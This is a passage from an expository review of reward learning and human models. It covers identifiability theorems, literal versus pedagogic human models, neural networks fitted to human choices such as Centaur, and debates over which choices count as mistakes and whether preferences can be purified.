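Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the behaviour itself. Suppose one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 units and another prefers coffee to tea by the same amount. With β at 1, the first chooses tea 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. An error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to mistake one person for the other, although their rankings are opposite. The same is true of every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

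Someone whose choices split almost evenly may be close to indifferent, but may also care a great deal and choose unreliably, so the split doesn't show that little is at stake. Excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because adding a large shaping term makes a reward function larger without changing the person's behaviour.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models will lead to better rewards, whereas Skalse and Abate conclude that reliable inference from human behaviour may be prohibitively difficult. Their theorems are compatible because they use different assumptions and measures.

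| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Which rewards are possible | Those that θ can describe, only one of which fits best | Any reward function, unless something is known in advance |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank |
| What the guarantee has to cover | The average over possible datasets | Every possible reward function |

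Whether a learned reward counts as wrong can depend on the distance measure. The rater who picks A 60% of the time has a lower β than the learner assumes. The learner's squared error is 0.35 by Hong and colleagues' measure but zero by Skalse and Abate's, because A still ranks above B. The near-indifferent tea and coffee drinkers have almost the same parameters but opposite rankings, so the difference between them is tiny by the first measure but not by the second. Hong and colleagues chose their measure because they could not assume anything about where a system would later use the reward. Some environments magnify even a tiny disagreement, so a system with a small error in θ may still behave badly.

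The assumption about possible rewards matters more. Carla and Dev can't both appear in an experiment where the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. It is also fair to object that nobody gains 901 units by entering a cafe and loses 1,000 by leaving. Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results might not apply if a learner ruled out such reward functions in advance. For instance, if a person cares about only one transition, a wrong discount factor can't change which policies are best. But that restriction would exclude even the woman who chose between two prizes, and an engineer has to be sure that the remaining reward functions include the true one.

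The more freedom a reward function has, the less the optimistic theorem applies. A driving system that estimates how much people care about speed, comfort and distance is fairly close to the experiments of Hong and colleagues. A reward model with billions of adjustable numbers is not, since many settings of those numbers will fit the same data. (The results on discounting and transitions matter less when raters compare single answers, and more when they judge an agent's work over many steps.)

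Skalse and Abate's results are about guarantees, so they don't show how often a slightly wrong model misleads a learner in practice. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, some slightly wrong models still helped, while others left the learner worse off than its prior. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

### Options the person never had

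A learner can have the right discount factor and the right β and still be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a woman orders soup, worth 1 to her, in a canteen where the curry has sold out. The learner assumes that the curry was available and that it is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0 to her. With β at 1, the learner's model predicts that she would choose soup 12% of the time if the curry were worth 3, and 73% of the time if it were worth 0. Her order lowers the learner's probability that the curry is worth 3 to her from 50% to 14%. After five such lunches, that probability is about one in 9,000.

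The opposite mistake does less harm here. If she rejects a curry that the learner wrongly treats as sold out, the probability stays at 50%, and the learner only misses some evidence. An engineer who isn't sure what someone could see or reach would do better to leave the doubtful options out, or to give the learner a probability that each was available.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, which showed that errors about the set of options can be catastrophic. Even a single missed fact can produce a large error by the measure of Hong and colleagues. If the woman does love curry, the learner expects her to order soup 12% of the time and she orders it every time, which is a divergence of 2.1. Checking the menu board would correct this error at least as well as a better account of her psychology would.

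### Doing a task and teaching it

Most IRL methods assume that a person acts only to get what she wants. If she knows a robot is learning from her, she may instead choose actions that make clear to it what she wants. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots should expect this, because people are good at teaching and at working out what others think.

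In their example, a woman wants to make soup with a robot that thinks she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. If the robot expects her to act as if it already knew the recipe, it fails to work out what she wants. If it expects her to be teaching it, it infers that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, and switches to soup.

With four possible recipes and β at 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the woman taught and the robot expected her to. The rate was 46% when she ignored what the robot knew and it took her actions at face value. With β at 1, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. The woman was simulated and taught exactly as the robot expected, so the result shows how much the richer model could help if it were correct.

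Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot's model of the human is wrong. They call a person literal if she just pursues her goal and pedagogic if she acts to teach the robot. A literal robot expects a literal person, and a pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic one. For example, a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass might start with even odds and then see a woman take the pavement. A literal person would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed, so a literal robot lowers the probability that it is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot reasons that she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it lowers the probability to 0. If she was only going for a walk, the pedagogic robot has become certain that the grass is forbidden, though she didn't mean to tell it that. If she was teaching,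 the literal robot is right to lower the probability but doesn't lower it enough.

Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person in any task where the person and the robot have the same payoff. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, as long as her teaching helps, because she is trying to teach the robot. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it models her correctly.

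They then tested both robots on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some participants played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. This second group tended to visit more of the safe colours and walk over them repeatedly. Each robot had to work out which colours were safe.

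As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teaching group. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. The literal robot did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

Part of the reason is that people varied. The literal model fit 90% of people playing for themselves better, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in the simulation, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

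A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' actions far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model. But the pedagogic robot inferred the safe colours no more accurately when it used the mixed model.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan explain this with a small example, adapted here to drinks. Three people want tea, and two of them nod while one shrugs. Six people want coffee, and two of them shrug while four point at the pot. Model 1 correctly assumes that a third of coffee drinkers shrug and the rest point, while Model 2 assumes that two thirds shrug and a third point. Both models are right about the tea drinkers. The observed behaviour is four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2.

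Most of Model 1's predictive advantage comes from predicting how many coffee drinkers point, which doesn't help a waiter, because under both models pointing can only mean coffee. Only the shrugs are ambiguous. If the waiter starts with even odds, Model 1 leaves him at even odds after a shrug, while Model 2 makes coffee twice as likely as tea. Two of the three people who shrugged did want coffee, so Model 2 is the better guide to what people ordered, even though it predicts their behavior less well. It assigns a probability of 0.148 to all nine correct orders, compared with 0.125 for Model 1.

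Model 2 wins only because its error offsets an error in the waiter's prior. He started with even odds, although twice as many people wanted coffee as tea. If he corrects the prior, Model 1 scores 0.148 and Model 2 falls to 0.128.

Errors in a human model can cancel in the same way. Suppose a woman values a prize at 2 and has a one-half chance of receiving it in five steps. She discounts by 0.8 per step and wrongly believes that the prize is certain, so she will pay up to 0.66 for it now. A learner that accounts for neither bias assumes that she discounts by 0.99 per step and that she knows the true odds. The table shows the value it infers from her price, and the price it would have predicted given the true value of 2.

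| Biases in the human model | Inferred value of the prize (true value 2) | Predicted price (true price 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| False certainty only | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| Impatience only | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Both | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A researcher who discovered one of the two biases and added it to the model would make the inference worse until someone added the other. Hong and colleagues' theorem allows for this because it links better inference to a closer match with behaviour, and given the prize's true value to her, each model with only one bias predicts her price less accurately than the model with neither. Engineers can detect the problem by testing a human model on people whose wants they already know. Without that knowledge, all four models fit the price of 0.66 perfectly, each by inferring a different value for the prize.

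## Learning the human model from data

When researchers know what people want in some tasks, they can use people's behavior in those tasks to fit a human model as well as test it. They can then use the fitted model to infer what people want in tasks where this is unknown. Researchers wouldn't have to specify every human bias by hand, and the model might capture biases that psychologists have not yet described.

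### A neural network in place of the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people. They replaced the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its adjustable numbers determine how it plans, so it can learn to make the same planning mistakes as a particular person.

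The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies matched the person's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. They combined these steps in two ways:

1. With known rewards, the network learned how the person plans from 7,000 tasks in which the researchers knew what she wanted. They then froze it and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
2. With a near-optimal start, the researchers knew none of her rewards. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner on 7,000 simulated tasks. They then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

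Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way in every task.

The simulated people moved around 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and any move could go astray. One person planned perfectly. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one who saw only nearby rewards, one who underestimated the chance of going astray, and one who overestimated it. The researchers also simulated a version of each with Boltzmann noise, for twelve people in all. To score each method, they planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Each average in the table covers six people.

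| Planner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that imitates Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network fitted with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network fitted from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for a perfect planner | 96% | 48% |

In each column, the fitted networks roughly matched or beat the better of the two fixed assumptions, and nobody had to know in advance which one was right. Known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the score was about 99%, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

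Shah and colleagues still concluded that planning with a neural network loses far more than learning someone's biases gains. With the perfect planner, an exact calculation earned 98% and the fitted networks earned 87% to 89%. The exact calculation also did well with the five biased people in the first column, although it ignored their biases. The researchers suggest that assuming perfect planning works here because these people usually reached the best square eventually, and a system that has identified the best square can go there and stay.

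The last row of the table limits this conclusion, because the exact calculation failed badly with noisy people. Over all twelve it averaged 72%, while the network fitted with known rewards averaged 90%. The researchers recommend a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases. Shah told Filan that he had also come to think better of the Boltzmann model, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He still expects it to lead to wrong conclusions when people make systematic mistakes.

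### Nearly ten thousand gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) fitted human models to real choices. They asked people to choose between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, and paid them according to one choice picked at random. Their dataset has 9,831 of these choice problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset.

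They trained a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions. The first could learn any curve for how much people value a payoff, but it had to multiply that value by the stated probability, as expected utility theory requires. The second could also learn a curve for how people weigh probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network received both gambles at once and could learn any rule. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

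| What the model allows | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|
| People weigh payoffs subjectively | 81.4% |
| People weigh payoffs and probabilities subjectively | 82.3% |
| Anything, including effects of one gamble on the other | 84.8% |
| A mixture of classic theories, chosen to suit the pair | 84.2% |

Classic theories did not capture that the value people place on a gamble depends on the gamble it is paired with, and especially on the payoffs of both. Prospect theory did worst on pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and on pairs that offered a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory on this dataset, although several allow for some kind of context effect.

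The unrestricted network predicts well but explains little, so the researchers built the mixture in the last row. It has two curves for payoffs, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two curves for probabilities, one of which exaggerates small chances. Smaller networks take both gambles as input and set how much each curve contributes.

A coin toss that wins 12 or loses 8 is worth 2 on average if losses and gains count equally, and −2 if losses count double. If a woman weighs losses differently depending on the alternative, she may accept the toss over one alternative and refuse it for another. A reward learner that gives the toss a single value would have to treat one of those choices as noise. The mixture predicts both choices, but it does not determine which of her two ways of weighing losses an assistant should adopt.

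Theory also reduced how much data the networks needed. With as few problems as earlier studies had, formulas written by researchers predicted better than the networks. A network restricted to the form of expected utility theory needed a quarter of the new data to overtake those formulas, and one restricted to the form of prospect theory needed a fifth. The mixture generalised as well as the unrestricted network from fewer problems. Reward learning is usually about individuals, though, and for them the mixture's advantage was small. After the researchers adjusted the mixture to each person, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

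### What the gamblers were doing besides choosing

A network trained on a large dataset can also learn effects of the conditions in which researchers collected it. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices Peterson and colleagues collected online through Amazon Mechanical Turk with a smaller set made by 446 people in university laboratories. When a network was trained on the laboratory choices, its predictions of the share of people choosing a gamble were typically off by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and about 17 points on the online ones. Networks trained on the online choices also did worse on the laboratory problems than on the online ones.

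The online participants' choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues therefore supposed that some online participants guessed and the rest chose less reliably. When they added this noise to the laboratory network, its typical error on the online problems fell from 17 points to 12, accounting for more than half of the discrepancy. Some of what looked like a general pattern in human choice may therefore have come from the online participants' haste or boredom.

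Their results also show that combining theory with machine learning can improve predictions. The laboratory set has only 150 problems, and networks trained on it alone learned patterns peculiar to it and failed on other data. The usual remedy, introduced by David Bourgin and colleagues, is to train the network first on choices simulated with BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's average payoff with several kinds of imagined outcome. Training first on simulated choices also helped networks trained on the online data, lowering their typical error on new laboratory problems from about 14 points to 12.

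Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to strategic choices by training neural networks on people's moves in more than 2,400 two-player games. The networks predicted those moves more accurately than existing theories did, and the researchers modified them to make them interpretable. They found that how people reasoned depended on the game, much as the value people place on a gamble depends on the other gamble on offer.

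### A learning rule that leaves out memory

The people in these experiments knew the payoffs and probabilities. People often have to find out by experience what an option is worth to them, and many psychologists describe this with one short rule:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Cohen, Jagadish and colleagues, illustrates a version of the rule with Pavlov's dog, which hears a bell before each piece of meat. All the dog remembers about the bell is one number, its estimated value. If the meat is worth 1, α is 0.5 and the bell's value starts at 0, the value rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three trials.

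Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested whether one number per option is enough to model people's choices. Over 150 rounds, 862 people chose among four options that each paid between 1 and 100 points, with payoffs that drifted over time. The researchers began with the best version of the simple rule they could find, which also allowed for forgetting and for a habit of repeating the last choice. They then replaced its parts with neural networks one at a time and tested how well each model predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit it, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

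| Model | Next choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Simple rule with forgetting and repetition | 60.6% |
| Any update rule, still with one value per option | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the other options' values | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network with memory | 68.3% |

Learning the update formula from data made almost no difference, and the network learned a formula close to the original. The original is therefore about as good as any formula that keeps one running value per option. Adding a separate memory made the model match the unrestricted network. In the model with memory, 60 points can be worth more or less depending on how long the person has been playing and what she has earned so far.

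In the experiment, people were more likely to stay with an option that had improved, but the simple rule can predict the opposite. Suppose a woman picks an option twice and gets 40 points and then 60. With α at 0.5 and a starting value of 50, her estimate moves to 45 and then to 52.5. If she instead gets 80 and then 60, it moves to 65 and then to 62.5. The rule predicts that she is more likely to stay with the option that fell from 80, because its running average is higher.

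If a person leaves an option whose points fell and stays with one whose points rose, a reward learner that assumes the simple rule must infer that she chooses erratically or likes the second option for some reason besides its points. But she may just expect the trend to continue. The simple rule is still a fair first approximation, but engineers shouldn't treat a departure from it as evidence about what someone wants.

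People also repeated choices far more than chance would predict, picking the same option about seven times in a row on average. Sometimes they tried all four options in sequence. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so part of the memory model's advantage could come from detecting what kind of person it is predicting. Their further checks suggest this does not explain the main results, though they accept it may have contributed.

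### A language model tuned on psychology experiments

The models so far each cover one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many with a single model, Centaur. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and everything each participant saw and did. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained an additional set 0.15% as large.

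The table gives the average log loss per response, so lower figures are better. The first row covers participants held out from training. The other rows cover experiments that were new to Centaur.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
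| Task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the recorded response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models, and it beat them in all but one experiment. In the second row, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the original story. Centaur's predictions also tracked people's response times more closely than the cognitive models' did, although it was not trained to predict them.

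Some of these comparisons favour Centaur. Its input for each prediction includes everything the participant has done so far, so it can pick up the participant's habits, whereas the cognitive models used one set of parameters for everyone. In the three-option task, the cognitive model kept the parameters that fitted a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data come from Western, educated and fairly rich populations.

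Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what that shows about cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and could in principle be fitted to any behaviour, human or not, so it offers no path to a theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes, and that Centaur's developers assume without argument that matching outputs is enough. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but rejects the theoretical claim.

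The Nature paper contains a partial answer. In one test, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, so the trained model is specific to people, even if the training method is not. The researchers also used Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain how participants chose between two products with expert ratings. Its explanation was that participants counted the good ratings and consulted the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed the better expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies predicted the choices as well as Centaur did.

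This makes Centaur useful for finding what a theory has missed. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* goes further and presents it as a model that both explains and predicts. In the Centaur paper, translating the model into a unified theory is still the next step.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also criticises the predictions themselves, arguing that Centaur may succeed without using the task as a person would. In May 2026, Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* covered research that attributes Centaur's success to memorised patterns, and noted that Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions by publication. A shortcut is plausible in a task like that of Eckstein and colleagues, where people repeat their choices so often that a program could predict many of them from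 earlier ones and ignore the points.

This criticism matters even more for reward learning than for psychology. An engineer could use Centaur as a human model by describing each candidate reward function in the instructions, getting the probability of a woman's next choice under each, and applying Bayes' rule. Suppose Centaur gives option A a probability of 90% when the instructions describe A as paying more, and 30% when they describe B as paying more. Her choice of A then triples the odds of the first reward function relative to the second. But Centaur could predict A just as accurately from her habit of repeating her earlier choices. If it therefore gives A 90% under both sets of instructions, her choice reveals nothing about what she wants.

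Ordinary language models also contain assumptions about people. Ryan Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the language models they tested predicted more rational choices than people actually make. A learner that relied on such a model would tend to treat people's mistakes as preferences. The finding may not hold for models from 2025 and 2026, which need separate testing. Peterson and colleagues' public data on choices between gambles would make a good test. Centaur's improvement over Llama suggests that training on human choices can correct at least some of a language model's errors about people.

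### Equal predictions and different rewards

The experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how far prediction and inference can diverge. Each method first inferred rewards and a planner from the perfect planner's behaviour. The researchers then moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and tested how well each method predicted the person's moves.

| Method | Moves predicted in new mazes | True reward earned |
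|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network fitted from a near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network fitted with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the person's moves inferred nearly worthless rewards, which is the failure Shah described to Filan. The most useful rewards came from a method that predicted moves little better than a random choice among the five available. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers prediction accuracy but does not explain why the better predictor inferred worse rewards. Testing on new mazes did not expose the problem, because the last network's errors about planning and about rewards still cancelled out.

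Two sensible models can also predict equally well. Suppose a woman will pay up to £6 to insure against a 5% chance of losing £100. She may know the odds and mind losing £100 as much as 120 separate losses of £1. Or she may mind it only as much as 100 such losses but treat the 5% chance as 6%. Both models predict that she will buy the insurance at £5.50. An assistant that corrected her estimate of the odds would buy it at that price under the first model but refuse it under the second, in which removing the risk is worth only £5 to her.

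More varied choices can separate these two explanations. If the chance of losing £100 rises to 50%, the first model predicts that she will pay up to £60, while the second predicts £50 if she judges even chances correctly. This is one reason to collect answers about thousands of different gambles instead of thousands of answers about the same one. More varied data cannot remove the deeper ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved exists.

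Setting the rewards in an experiment also narrows that ambiguity, because it fixes one of the two unknowns, but only if participants want what the experimenter thinks they want. Eckstein and colleagues paid people £12 an hour regardless of how many points they won. Most participants clearly tried to win points, since they did better than chance in 4,085 of 4,134 blocks. But some may also have been curious or keen to finish. If researchers fit a model that assumes participants wanted only points, they will mistake the effects of any such motive for part of how people learn.

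Paying for performance helps, although £20 may be worth less than twice as much to someone as £10. Filan mentioned a design that avoids this by paying in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize, so they should be worth twice as much as one to someone who weighs probabilities correctly. But people's choices in Peterson and colleagues' gambles suggest that they exaggerate small chances, so the experimenter would have to assume that participants lack one of the biases the experiment is supposed to measure.

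A human model fitted in this way has to apply to goals that no experimenter set. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people probably have special habits for particular kinds of problem. Thomas and colleagues found large differences even between two groups choosing among similar gambles. Centaur's results with new stories and new tasks are more encouraging, but they only show that patterns of behaviour carry over between experiments, where the experimenter usually sets the goal.

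Some everyday records could provide a closer match. A navigation app records the destination a driver enters, so a researcher could fit a model of the driver's route planning to some trips, then test whether it can infer the destination of other trips when that information is withheld. The data would reflect the driver's own goals in her own surroundings. They would still cover only goals that she can state precisely and reach within the hour, and a model of how she plans a route may not predict well how she makes other kinds of choices, such as choosing a career.

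## Which choices count as mistakes

Most choices, unlike a trip planned with a navigation app, come with no record of what the person wanted, and sometimes she had no settled preference before someone asked. Even a model that predicted all her choices perfectly would not show which ones express what she wants. Somebody has to make an assumption about that, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

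### Answers that depend on the question

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment on how much students valued a coffee mug. They gave some students a mug and asked at which prices they would sell it back. They asked others to choose, at each of the same prices, between receiving a mug and receiving the money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so the way they put the question very probably caused the difference.

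Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that loss aversion can explain the gap between the sellers' $7.12 and the choosers' $3.12, since the sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one. But this explanation doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

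No student in that experiment answered both questions. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had already found contradictions within individuals, using pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a good chance of a small prize, and the other had a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose a woman prefers a 90% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $90, but would sell the first bet for $8 and the second only for $12. A reward learner would rank the first bet higher if fitted to her choice and the second higher if fitted to her prices. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with controls for the explanations economists were likely to offer, and the reversals remained.

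A person's state when she chooses can affect her choice as much as the question does. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, even when the delivery time was the same.

Findings like these suggest that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever the question brings to mind. RLHF assumes that raters have preferences to report, as Lambert acknowledges. On many matters they do. Unlike mugs or snacks, electricity tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, because every supplier sells the same electricity. Infante and colleagues therefore accept that someone who pays too much because the tariffs are complicated has made a mistake.

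### Four tests for a smoker

If a woman smokes every day, says she wants to quit, and has tried three times, an assistant that orders her shopping has to decide whether to include cigarettes.

A reward-learning system could count only the choices a smoker makes with full information and enough time as evidence of what she wants. That excludes a cigarette she lit without thinking, but includes both a carton she bought unhurriedly after reading the warning on it and her decision to sign up for a course to help her quit. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue for steering people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The last condition might exclude the carton, but only by assuming that buying it was a lapse of self-control, which the test was supposed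 to establish.

Another test is what she endorses on reflection. She would probably say that she would be better off quitting, and the test respects her authority over her own life. But her answer may depend on which arguments she hears. The statistician Leonard Savage encountered this problem when he considered two choices between gambles. He later rewrote them as lotteries with 100 tickets:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
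|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The table shows why these preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble in a pair he takes. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. Savage therefore changed his mind about Gambles 3 and 4, although he still felt drawn to his original answer.

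Other people reflect and reach a different conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about which answers to such problems were rational. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. The smoker might likewise reach one conclusion after talking to her doctor and another after an evening with friends who smoke. Google DeepMind (2020) adds that people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. After three failed attempts, the smoker may sincerely say that she no longer minds smoking.

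The assistant could instead ask what she will later regret. If she develops lung disease at 60, she will probably regret having smoked. If she is healthy at 90, she may not, though she took the same risk. Her values may also have changed by then. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it is hard to say how much weight to give a person's past, present and future selves when they disagree.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using people's judgements of one another, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Most people today would probably say that someone who has tried three times to quit smoking is making a mistake when she lights a cigarette. This approach gives the firmest answer of the four, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give reasons to distrust it. Judgements of rationality vary between and within cultures, and people tend not to notice their own biases. A learner trained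 on such judgements would learn about the judges as well as the smoker, and the judges might disapprove of smoking whether or not she wanted to quit, just as many people would call it a mistake to climb without ropes or to join a convent.

### Setting aside suspect choices

Economists met this problem before AI researchers did, because they usually measure a person's welfare by how well her preferences are satisfied. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule for people whose choices conflict. Roughly, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, this rule can't rank options in a circle, and no other rule ranks more options without overruling some of her choices.

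Suppose someone would sell her mug for $7.12 or more but, if offered a choice between a mug and money, would take the money at $3.12 or more. She prefers the mug to $3 and prefers $8 to the mug whichever question she is asked, so the rule ranks those options. At $5 she would keep the mug if asked to sell it but take the money if asked to choose, so the rule gives no ranking. An assistant could safely sell her mug for $8 but would have no basis for accepting $5.

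Bernheim and Rangel suggest settling more cases by discarding choices made in suspect conditions. According to Infante and colleagues, these conditions impair a person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out her decision. Suppose the smoker always chooses nicotine gum at breakfast and a cigarette in a bar. The basic rule ranks neither above the other. If craving in the bar counts as an impairment, only the breakfast choices remain, so the gum ranks as better for her. If she chose a cigarette everywhere, the basic rule would rank smoking above the gum, even if she said she wanted to quit.

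A psychologist can measure whether craving narrows someone's attention, but hunger and grief probably narrow it too, and few people would discard every choice made by someone hungry or grieving. The idea of impairment doesn't help with the mug example either, because the students understood both questions.

### The rational agent inside the psychological one

Other economists correct choices instead of discarding them. In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but her answers are not fully consistent. The doctor fits prospect theory to her answers, removes the loss aversion and the distorted probabilities, and uses what remains to choose for her.

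Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of adding four healthy years and a 40% chance of taking four away, for an average gain of 0.8 years. A patient who counts losses double would value it at 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8 and refuse it. The corrected model would accept it on her behalf, and so would a reward learner that includes loss aversion in its model of her choices but leaves it out when it plans for her. Accepting helps her if her loss aversion is a mistake, but overrides her if losing four years is twice as bad for her as gaining four is good.

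Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, and argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Correcting the shell's faults would supposedly reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. They think nobody has given a reason to believe these preferences exist. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

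They illustrate the objection with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but these facts may not determine which is better, all things considered. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, so his choices could depend on the display just as Joe's do. He could make himself consistent by adopting an arbitrary rule, such as always taking the fruit, but that would not reveal a preference Joe had all along.

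Defenders of purification have several replies. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, and denies that satisfying them makes her life go well. An economist who agrees can dismiss a distorted preference as poor evidence. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. We could then ask which preferences would fit with the rest of her attitudes, without supposing that some part of her has already worked them out. This avoids the implausible psychology, but more than one set of preferences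 may fit.

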